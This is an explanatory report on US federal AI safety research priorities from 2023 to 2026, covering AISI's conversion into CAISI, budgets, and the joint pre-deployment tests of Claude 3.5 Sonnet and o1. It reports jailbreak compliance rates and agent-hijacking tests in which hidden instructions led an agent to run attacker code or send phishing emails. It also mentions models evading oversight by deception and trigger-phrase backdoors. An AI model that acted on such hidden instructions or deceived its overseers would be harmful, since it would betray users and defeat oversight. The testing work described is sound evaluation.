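# United States federal AI safety research priorities, 2024 to 2026

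## Who sets federal AI safety research priorities, and how do they become funded work?

Federal AI safety research is work that US government agencies conduct or fund on how artificial intelligence systems fail, how people attack or misuse them, and how operators can keep them under control. No single office directs it. The President and his staff name priorities, Congress provides the money, and the agencies choose the projects. Because these steps follow different schedules, a topic can appear in a White House plan a year or more before any researcher receives funding to study it.

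The priorities changed when President Trump took office in January 2025. President Biden's administration had organized the work around "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and in November 2023 it announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a unit for testing advanced models. President Trump's administration withdrew the executive order behind that work, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and published its own priorities in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Both administrations wanted tests of whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, but they described the purpose of those tests very differently.

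### The offices that choose and the agencies that do the work

Two offices close to the President shape research across the government. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which dates from 1976, advises him on science and coordinates the agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) assembles his yearly spending proposal, so an agency seeking money for a new line of research must first persuade OMB's staff. OSTP helps OMB review the research part of that proposal, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a yearly account of federal computing research for Congress. OSTP also led the drafting of the AI Action Plan.

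The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing that January, describes several of the agencies involved. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops AI guidance and standards and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds AI research and education, mostly at universities. The Energy Department's Office of Science also funds AI research, some of it classified, and the department oversees the national laboratories, which operate three of the world's fastest supercomputers.

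The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) belongs to the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. It runs programs with a technical goal and an end date, and pays companies and universities to reach the goal. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does similar work for the intelligence agencies, under the Director of National Intelligence. Outsiders have trouble following IARPA's spending because the National Science and Technology Council lists it as a participant in federal computing research but gives no figure for it in the council's budget tables.

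The council estimates AI research budgets for fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) at $549.4 million for NSF, $323.9 million for DARPA and $47.1 million for NIST. The tables do not separate safety research from other AI research.

### What the research terms mean

*Interpretability* is research into why an AI system produces a given output. For example, if a model labeled a photograph of a mole as cancerous, interpretability researchers would try to find out whether the label was based on the mole or on the ruler a doctor had placed beside it.

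*Adversarial robustness* is a system's ability to keep working as intended while someone attacks it. An attacker might hide an instruction in a web page, hoping that an AI assistant will read the page and forward its user's email. A robust assistant carries on with the task its user gave it.

*AI control* is the least settled of these terms. The House Science Committee describes it as "ensuring AI systems remain in human control", while the post *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, about a DARPA program, gives its objective as "ensuring reliable performance". These are different problems, since an AI agent that stops deleting files when its operator tells it to is under control in the committee's sense, even if it was doing the job badly. Some researchers outside government use the term more narrowly, for safeguards that would hold even if the model were working against its operators.

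An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a system can do, how it fails or how well its safeguards work. A tester might give a model fifty programs with known security flaws and count how many it can break into without help. In red-teaming, a common form of evaluation, testers act as attackers and look for flaws.

*Assurance* is evidence that a system will perform within stated limits, good enough to support a decision to use it. A test shows what a drone did on the days of the test, but a commander has better grounds for approving a flight if engineers can prove that the drone's software will never steer it outside a set area. In February 2026, DARPA opened CLARA, a program that seeks this kind of proof. According to *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026), CLARA aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, so that systems keep the flexibility of machine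 learning and gain the checkable proofs of automated reasoning.

### Executive Orders 14110 and 14179

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a written instruction to the executive branch, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4 contains most of the provisions relevant to safety researchers. NIST's main tasks, due within 270 days (by 26 July 2024), were to establish guidelines for red-teaming, write a companion on generative AI to its AI Risk Management Framework (a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI), and start an effort on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Energy Secretary had the same 270 days to plan testbeds and tools that could show whether a model's output posed a nuclear, chemical or biological threat.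 The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on ways to label and detect AI-generated content.

The order tied this research to regulation by requiring companies developing the most powerful models to give the government the results of their red-team tests, which were to be based on NIST's guidelines. Until the Commerce Secretary set another threshold, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

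Trump revoked Order 14110 through Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A note in CounselStack's online copy of *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* gives the exact clause. Three days later he signed Order 14179. The two-page text in the Federal Register (2025) sets no research tasks. Its policy is "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave three advisers 180 days to submit an action plan for that policy. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110 and identify anything that obstructed the new policy. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those items where the law allowed.

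The revocation therefore removed the instruction behind Biden-era research but did not end the work immediately, because a review would decide what happened to each task. Work based on a statute had better protection. Congress had directed NIST, through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, to create the AI Risk Management Framework, so the framework did not depend on Biden's order. The Action Plan called only for revising the framework to remove its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

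### "Safe", "trustworthy" and "secure"

Order 14110 defines red-teaming and watermarking but not "safe", "secure" or "trustworthy", so readers have to infer those meanings from use. In the order, *AI safety* is about preventing serious harm from malfunction or misuse. Its description of high-risk models includes those that could escape human oversight through deception, a concern that people outside the field might not expect in a 2023 federal document.

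*Trustworthy AI* is the broadest of the three labels. NIST's January 2023 risk framework lists safety as one of seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, along with others such as reliability, privacy and fairness. A study of bias in hiring software therefore counts as trustworthy AI research even if nobody considers the software dangerous.

Federal writers use *AI security* to mean either protecting an AI system from attackers, such as someone who tampers with its training data, or protecting the country from people who use AI as a weapon. CAISI's June 2025 mandate emphasizes the second meaning and names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as risks.

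After January 2025, federal documents used "security" for much of what they had previously called "safety". In its May 2026 supplement, the National Science and Technology Council lists interpretability and controllability under "Security and resilience of AI systems". The supplement's description of AI research does not use the word "safety", which appears instead under robotics, usually as "physical safety". A search of the later documents for "AI safety" will therefore miss much of the relevant work.

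The wording changed again in autumn 2026. NSF's page on AI research is now titled *Super Intelligence*, President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### How a priority becomes a project

Neither order provided funding. Biden told the Energy Department to carry out its testing plan only as far as "available appropriations" allowed, and Trump's order has a similar condition. The funding process usually starts with an annual memo in which OMB and OSTP tell agencies which research to favor in their next budgets. Boston University, in *Federal Government Releases Fiscal Year 2027 Research Priorities* (2025), called the memo a forecast of what the President will request. The agencies send proposals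 to OMB, the President sends Congress a budget request, and Congress passes an appropriation, the law that provides the money. An agency can then publish a solicitation (a public call for proposals), review the replies and make awards.

This process is slow. OMB and OSTP issued their memo for fiscal year 2027 in September 2025, a full year before that fiscal year began. Official accounts can obscure the delay. The council's supplement presents the fiscal year 2026 request as support for the AI Action Plan, but the President sent Congress that request on 2 May 2025, almost twelve weeks before the plan came out.

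Congress can also disregard the President's request. For fiscal year 2026, the President proposed $836.4 million for NSF's computing research, less than half of the previous year's estimate. According to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, Congress largely preserved research funding when it finished the fiscal year 2026 appropriations in January 2026. The President then proposed deep cuts again. A news report about a proposed cut is therefore weak evidence that any project lost its funding.

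Lawmakers can direct spending in more detail through the statement that accompanies an appropriation. For fiscal year 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill*, they set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for work through CAISI. NIST could therefore spend much less than $10 million on the CAISI work and still comply.

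Interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness have together gone through most of the steps from federal priority to funded work. The White House's July 2025 Action Plan recommended that DARPA lead a program on all three, with CAISI and NSF as partners. DARPA (2026) quotes this recommendation in its report responding to it. Two months after the plan, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025), from the heads of OMB and OSTP, listed interpretability, "controllability" and adversarial robustness among its areas of emphasis for AI, along with better evaluation methods.

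DARPA published its report on the program, AI Forge, in June 2026, along with a request for information. In response to such a request, which comes before a solicitation, universities describe what they could contribute but receive no awards. A call for short abstracts and a "Pitch Day" were to follow. In August 2026, thirteen months after the Action Plan, the program's forum page, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, listed 129 participating institutions, no open challenges and no active projects. AI Forge had partners and a research agenda by then, and this may be an ordinary pace for a program backed by three agencies. Still, the Action Plan's recommendation should not count as funded research from the day the White House published it.

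The federal priority on interpretability and adversarial robustness was still waiting for its first solicitation when it dropped out of the budget guidance for fiscal year 2028. *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), the memo that sets that year's priorities, mentions neither topic. Its AI priority is the Genesis Mission, an effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI, which it contrasts with subfields of AI research that already have plentiful private funding. An agency could still present interpretability as foundational research, which the memo favors in general terms, but its budget staff would have to make that case themselves. A year earlier, they could have cited a line in that year's memo.

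### Timeline, October 2023 to November 2026

The last two entries belong to a reorganization that was still under way in November 2026. It includes the Super Intelligence Force, which the White House launched to implement an accord with six AI developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that, under the plan, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own organization for safety and security standards.

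| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with testing and guidance tasks for NIST and the Energy Department. |
| November 2023 | The Biden administration announces AISI, a unit of NIST. |
| May 2024 | AISI publishes its strategic vision. |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Order 14110. |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Order 14179, which calls for an action plan and a review of earlier work. |
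| June 2025 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turns AISI into CAISI. |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan. |
| 23 September 2025 | OMB and OSTP include interpretability and adversarial robustness in the research priorities for fiscal year 2027. |
| January 2026 | Congress completes the fiscal year 2026 appropriations, with up to $10 million for work through CAISI. |
| June 2026 | DARPA publishes its report on AI Forge. |
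| 21 July 2026 | OSTP and OMB issue the priorities for fiscal year 2028, which center on the Genesis Mission. |
| By 8 October 2026 | The White House launches the Super Intelligence Force (Daws). |
| By 8 November 2026 | CAISI has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (Associated Press). |

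## What did the US AI Safety Institute plan and carry out in 2024?

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) published its research plan on 21 May 2024, about six months after the Biden administration announced the institute. By the time President Trump took office in January 2025, AISI had tested two commercial models before their release and drafted guidance on preventing misuse. President Biden also assigned it a list of national security tasks in October 2024, but most of them were due after he left office.

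### The strategic vision of May 2024

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo released the plan, which the department called a strategic vision, as governments and AI companies gathered for a summit in Seoul. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists two principles, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. The first was a response to people who thought safety work slowed the industry. The second helps explain why the administration put the institute inside NIST, an agency that specializes in measurement.

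The department named several problems for AISI to work on. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) had no standard metrics, methods for testing and validating it were underdeveloped, and there was little coordination within the United States or between countries. Without standard metrics, two developers could test their models with different questions and numbers of attempts, and each could report that its model gave little help to a would-be bioterrorist. Nobody could then tell which model was more dangerous.

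AISI set itself three goals. The first was to advance the science of AI safety by testing advanced models and doing technical research. The second was to spread good safety practices by writing guidelines on evaluations and on reducing risks. The third was to support institutions and coordination, which included helping to launch an international network of AI safety institutes. AISI also opened an office in the San Francisco area, where it hoped to recruit.

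The plan covered harms to individual rights, public safety and national security, as well as risks to human oversight or control of AI systems. AISI's published tests were much narrower and mostly covered skills that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or misuse biology.

### Access to unreleased models

AISI needed a developer's permission to test a model before release. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, AISI and the companies would also study together how to evaluate and reduce risks, and AISI would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

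Executive Order 14110 already required some developers to hand over the results of their own red-team tests. AISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic let government staff run tests themselves, but they were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding. AISI could tell a company about a problem it had found, but had no power to delay the release.

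### How the joint tests worked

AISI ran its two published pre-deployment evaluations with the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. They evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. The two institutes ran separate tests and gave the developers their findings before each release. They published the Claude results on 19 November and the o1 results on 18 December.

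Both evaluations covered biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development. The Claude evaluation also covered safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from answering harmful requests.

In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent that could use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the procedure in their technical report on Claude. The testers' software sent the model a task, a list of tools and a record of what had happened so far. The model proposed an action, such as running a short program. The software carried out the action in an isolated virtual environment and sent back the result. This cycle repeated until the model finished the task or ran out of steps.

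For cybersecurity, both institutes used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system and find a hidden string of text. AISI took 40 challenges from Cybench, a public collection that Stanford researchers assembled from hacking competitions. In the o1 evaluation, each model had ten attempts at every challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and the main score counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. This scoring is reasonable because an attacker can often keep trying until something works.

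The UK institute had 47 challenges. It had developed 32 of them privately, partly to reduce the risk that a model had seen the answers in training. Its experts rated the challenges by difficulty. An "apprentice" challenge required the skills of someone with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience.

The biology questions came from LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. They cover tasks such as working out the steps needed to clone a piece of DNA and finding the fault in a laboratory protocol. For questions on cloning and on DNA and protein sequences, AISI also gave the models a programming environment with biology software. To test AI development, AISI asked each model to improve a machine-learning system and scored the result from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (the most improvement humans had achieved).

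### What the tests found

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* give the main capability scores. In each, the testers compared the new model with models already available.

| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best model compared with Claude | o1 | Best model compared with o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges (AISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
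| Apprentice-level hacking challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning systems (AISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of these differences are too small to mean much. The Claude evaluation had only 14 apprentice-level challenges, so 36% against 29% is five solved challenges against four. When the UK institute compared the same Claude model with o1 a month later, on 13 apprentice-level challenges, Claude scored 46%. The o1 figure is also uncertain. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in the opening summary of their technical report and 36% in the detailed results. The table uses 36%, as does NIST's summary.

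The Cybench result is better evidence that o1 had gained some capability. o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did. Still, no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. The testers may have underestimated o1, because the early version they received often made mistakes when calling tools and formatting its answers. They adjusted their software to help it recover, and warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher.

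In biology, Claude did much worse than human experts on cloning, protocols and scientific figures. It did about as well as they did on reading tables and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences. Without the added software, however, Claude scored well below the experts on sequences, so someone who tested only the model itself would have underestimated what a user with ordinary tools could do.

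None of this shows how much Claude would help a person make a biological weapon, because a model can sometimes pick the right option by ruling out the wrong ones, and AISI left out questions about weapons. Its staff suggested a more direct test, in which people would carry out real laboratory tasks with an AI system's help. The UK institute chose not to publish its own biology findings.

To test the upgraded Claude model's safeguards, the UK institute used a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards) that it had developed against the previous version, without tuning it further. Claude complied with 77.8% of requests from a set of harmful questions on the first try, and with 97.8% in at least one of five tries. The jailbreak barely affected the model's accuracy on a set of difficult but harmless science questions, which fell from 60.6% to 60.1%. When Claude worked as an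 agent, a simple template raised its compliance with malicious tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

AISI's own tests supported the same conclusion. The institute scored Claude's answers to harmful requests from 1 (no help) to 5 (exceptional help). Without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers received a 1, but with any of four jailbreaks, at least half received a 4 or a 5.

The upgraded Claude resisted one public attack better than its predecessor, complying with 19% of requests within 20 tries, compared with 53% for the older model. This improvement offers limited protection because an attacker can choose a different jailbreak. However, AISI tested only the built-in safeguards, and NIST noted that developers can have other measures against misuse. The institutes did not run a safeguard test on o1, and the version they received lacked some of the protections planned for release.

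Both technical reports include a warning that the results do not indicate whether a model is safe or appropriate to release. The institutes had limited time with each model, spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and expected users to find better techniques later. The exercise was therefore quite a weak safety check on Claude and o1, but it did show that government testers could get access to a model, find weaknesses in it and report them to the developer before the model was released.

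### The draft guidance on misuse

In July 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) released the first draft of its main guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), for developers whose models could cause serious harm if misused. In the draft, "dual-use" refers to abilities that have both helpful and harmful applications. For instance, a model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair its product or help a criminal break into it. The voluntary guidance advised developers to anticipate such misuse, measure the risk, protect their models from theft and have adequate safeguards in place before release.

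*Intersections of AI Work at NIST*, a set of slides by NIST's director (Locascio, 2024), lists the draft as one of five products that NIST delivered in response to Executive Order 14110. The other four included software for testing how models respond to attacks and a guide to the risks of generative AI, though not all of them were AISI's work.

AISI published a second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump's inauguration. It added two appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and the other on cyber misuse, according to FR Tracker's copy of the official notice. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI development, had sent detailed comments on the first draft, and it later wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

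The second comment period closed on 15 March 2025, under the new administration. In December 2025, the timeline kept by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, still showed no final version. Developers could use the draft voluntarily, but AISI did not finalize it before the institute was renamed.

### Tests of agent hijacking

AISI's last technical work under Biden was about agent hijacking, the use of hidden instructions to make an AI agent act against its user. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published on 17 January 2025, describes the experiments. AISI staff used AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent does routine jobs in simulated settings such as an office or a bank. Each trial combines a legitimate task with a hidden malicious one, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out the malicious task. The agent ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet,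 which AISI had tested before its release.

The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers then wrote new attacks aimed at this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. Across a set of malicious tasks, repeated attempts also raised the average success rate, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. A developer that relied on the original attacks could have wrongly concluded that its agent was fairly secure.

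AISI also added more damaging malicious tasks, including running an attacker's code on the user's machine and sending phishing emails. The improved test was more useful to other researchers than another score for a single model because they could reuse it on later systems.

### The National Security Memorandum and TRAINS

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, which made AISI the government's main point of contact with companies for testing frontier models. Locascio listed AISI's assignments five days later. AISI had 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, issue detailed guidance on evaluating and managing risks, and develop or recommend benchmarks for capabilities that could threaten public safety or national security. It had 270 days to send its first annual report to the President's national security adviser.

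AISI was also to work with other agencies on tests involving classified information. The Energy Department had the leading role on nuclear and radiological risks. Its National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, was to build the capacity to test quickly whether a model could create or worsen such risks. The department was also to set up a pilot project with facilities for classified chemical and biological tests. The National Security Agency (NSA) was to develop classified tests of offensive cyber capabilities.

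AISI and the Energy Department divided the work this way because AISI had the relationships with AI companies, while the department's laboratories had the weapons scientists and secure computers. A tester needs to know a good deal about weapon design to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, and much of that knowledge is secret.

In November 2024, the Commerce Department set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which AISI chaired. Its first members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments and the National Institutes of Health, and included the NSA and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. They were to share expertise and computing facilities, develop new evaluation methods and carry out joint red-team exercises.

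The o1 evaluation was a small example of this kind of cooperation, although NIST did not present it as a TRAINS project. Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the models' hacking attempts and commented on how difficult and realistic the challenges were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

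### What remained undone in January 2025

AISI had made some progress on each of its three goals. It had tested models, drafted guidance and helped launch both TRAINS and the international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. But several parts of the plan had produced no public results.

AISI had published no evaluation of harms to individual rights and no test of whether a model would deceive its operators or resist their control. The AI development tests came closest to the latter, but they measured whether a model could improve another AI system, not whether it would escape human oversight while doing so.

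Standard metrics, one of the gaps identified in the May 2024 plan, were still missing. AISI's main published scores came from benchmarks built by outside researchers, though AISI fixed faults in Cybench and extended AgentDojo. TRAINS had published no results two months after it was created.

Some of this work was not due yet. The 180-day assignments in Biden's memorandum were due by 22 April 2025, and the annual report by 21 July. AISI had published a pre-deployment evaluation of only one model released after Biden signed the memorandum, o1, since Claude had come out two days before the signing. The Trump administration inherited the remaining assignments and could decide whether to continue them.

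## What changed when the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that AISI would become CAISI. The center kept AISI's tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks and its voluntary agreements with AI companies. Lutnick left out AISI's assignments on autonomous AI systems and civil rights, and added others on foreign AI and American competitiveness. In the four months before the announcement, the institute's director left, and most of its staff had reason to expect dismissal.

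### Departures and staff cuts at NIST

Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's first director, left on 5 February 2025 after about a year. According to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025), she wrote on LinkedIn that the institute's mission "remains vital to the future of AI innovation". NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had stepped down at the start of the year, so neither body had a permanent head. The week after Kelly left, the US delegation to an international AI summit in Paris included no one from AISI.

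On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people. The planned cuts targeted probationary employees, who are usually in their first year and are easier to fire. Meyer's *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (2025) reported that most AISI staff were on probation because the institute was so new. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the planned cuts "a gift to China".

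The firings were much smaller than those predicted in February, when reports said the cuts would gut AISI. Axios (2025) reported that NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on 3 March. Of these, 42 worked in the offices for CHIPS, a program that subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing, and none were technical staff.

Even so, NIST lost more people over the year than the February plan would have removed. Zhang (2026) reports in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* that more than 700 left in 2025 and the agency shrank by 17%. Only about 80 of them used the deferred resignation program, which offered months of pay to people who agreed to resign. NIST completed no formal layoffs. A federal hiring freeze made it hard to replace the people who left.

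NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which works on AI standards, lost about 89 people and had 289 left, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The laboratory's director, Kevin Stine, told an advisory board that the losses had forced it to choose among its activities, and that it would put work matching the administration's priorities first. None of these counts covers AISI separately, so they don't show how many of its testers stayed.

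### New wording for the research consortium

AISI also worked with outside researchers through a consortium of more than 280 organizations. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract that lets a federal laboratory share staff, equipment and data with a partner but not fund it. Biometric Update reported that NIST sent members a new version of the agreement in early March 2025.

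EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, a reprint of a WIRED article, reports that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It also removed work on authenticating content, tracking its origin and labeling AI-generated material. NIST instead asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias", which echoes Executive Order 14179. One working group was to develop testing tools that would expand America's global position in AI.

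Biometric Update presents this as an instruction to scientists to delete the terms from their own objectives. WIRED makes the narrower claim that NIST rewrote an agreement. A university in the consortium could presumably still study whether hiring software discriminates, but it could no longer cite the agreement as a reason to do so.

One researcher, who asked WIRED for anonymity for fear of reprisal, expected the change to lead to unfair and unsafe AI. Stella Biderman, who runs Eleuther, a nonprofit that worked with AISI, was less surprised. She thought the changes came more or less directly from the White House and that the institute had to rewrite its plan to survive. WIRED could not establish whether the White House was involved, or whether the new wording would affect most researchers' work.

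NIST later removed "safety" from the consortium's name as well, renaming it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. In its notice of the change, NIST cited Executive Order 14179 and the AI Action Plan.

### Lutnick's statement, task by task

Days before the announcement, the administration still planned to keep "safety" in the institute's name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on 29 May that an early draft of the press release gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before. The Commerce Department published the final version five days later as *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Lutnick could change the institute's duties with a press release because Congress had never set them in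 law. A 2024 bill to authorize a similar center was approved by the House Science Committee but did not become law.

Lutnick gave CAISI six tasks, including writing guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems and helping industry develop voluntary standards. AISI had done similar work, but in his October 2024 National Security Memorandum (White House, 2024), President Biden had asked it for guidance on "safety, security, and trustworthiness", of which Lutnick kept only security.

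CAISI would also make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. He told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The statement does not define "demonstrable", which may mean risks that testers can already measure, such as a model's ability to break into a server, rather than ones that researchers mostly expect from later models, such as evading human control. The words "such as" leave room for other risks, though.

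Two of the tasks were about foreign AI. CAISI would assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. It would also look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden behavior that appears only in response to a chosen trigger). For example, a backdoor in a free Chinese model could make a company's coding assistant write insecure code when a user's request contains a certain phrase.

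CAISI would coordinate its evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments, OSTP and the intelligence agencies. This largely continued existing practice, since AISI already worked with several of these agencies through TRAINS.

Lutnick also asked CAISI to represent American interests abroad by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and helping to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. The center would stay within NIST and work with other parts of the Commerce Department, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls.

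Lutnick introduced these tasks by complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. It is unclear which AISI standards he meant, because the institute's guidance and company agreements were voluntary, and President Trump had already revoked Order 14110, including its reporting requirement.

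In an opinion piece published the day after the announcement, Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick promised both to hold AI to national security standards and to free innovators from them. Lutnick had been clearer at his confirmation hearing. Meyer reports that he praised NIST's AI scientists there and argued for a "light-touch model" like the government's voluntary approach to cybersecurity. The six tasks fit that model fairly well.

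### The 2024 and 2025 mandates compared

The 2024 column below combines AISI's strategic vision of May 2024 with its assignments in Biden's memorandum. The 2025 column comes from Lutnick's statement. "Removed" means the statement has no equivalent item. Lutnick did not mention the memorandum, so an omission is weaker evidence than an explicit ban.

| Subject | 2024 mandate | 2025 mandate | Change |
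|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science of AI safety | No equivalent | Removed |
| Purpose | No equivalent task | Evaluate and enhance US innovation in commercial AI | Added |
| Purpose | Guidelines on safety, security and trustworthiness | Guidelines on security, and help with voluntary standards | Reworded |
| Risks covered | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | The same three | Kept |
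| Risks covered | System autonomy | No equivalent | Removed |
| Risks covered | Human rights, civil rights and civil liberties | No equivalent | Removed |
| Risks covered | No equivalent task | Backdoors and malign influence in adversaries' AI | Added |
| Role toward companies | Main government contact for AI developers | Main government contact for industry | Kept |
| Role toward companies | Voluntary tests before and after release | Voluntary agreements and tests, with no timing given | Reworded |
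| Role abroad | Help launch a network of AI safety institutes | No equivalent | Removed |
| Role abroad | No equivalent task | Assess foreign AI and international competition | Added |
| Role abroad | No equivalent task | Help ensure US dominance of AI standards | Added |
| Attitude to regulation | No power to regulate | No power to regulate | Kept |
| Attitude to regulation | No equivalent task | Oppose burdensome foreign regulation of US technology | Added |

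The institute's role toward companies changed least. In October 2024, a White House fact sheet called AISI "U.S. industry's primary port of contact" in the government. Lutnick later called CAISI "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government". A company with an unreleased model to test would have dealt with the same part of NIST under either president.

On system autonomy, Biden's memorandum required AISI to test whether models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether they could automate the development of other dangerous models. A test for malicious behavior might give an agent access to a simulated company network and check whether it attacks other machines without step-by-step human direction. CAISI could still run such a test under Lutnick's mandate because it overlaps with cybersecurity, but CAISI was no longer specifically assigned to do so.

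### CAISI's focus areas in March 2026

Nine months after the announcement, NIST (2026) presented CAISI's work to its advisory committee. It listed five focus areas:

- support the diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the US economy
- shape the international environment to support the adoption of US AI
- track strategic competition between the United States and China
- support the secure deployment of US AI
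- protect US AI from adversaries

Adoption was more prominent here than in Lutnick's six tasks, where it came up only in connection with foreign AI. CAISI was also preparing roundtables with OSTP on what prevented hospitals, banks and schools from adopting AI, and it planned to use the results to choose evaluation projects. A hospital might hesitate to buy a system that summarizes patient records because it has no good way to check the summaries. Such an evaluation could help with both safety and sales, but CAISI's stated goal was to lower barriers to adoption.

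The rest of the presentation looked much more like AISI's program. CAISI tested models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities and still chaired TRAINS. It had agreements with three frontier model developers, up from AISI's two. The agreements still provided access to models before and after release, and they waived the companies' terms of service so that testers could try to break the safeguards. The clearest addition was a set of evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's.

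### A new name or a new mission?

Carson, who had attacked the threatened staff cuts in February, welcomed Lutnick's announcement, calling it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that CAISI would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities, but with more attention to the potential of commercial AI.

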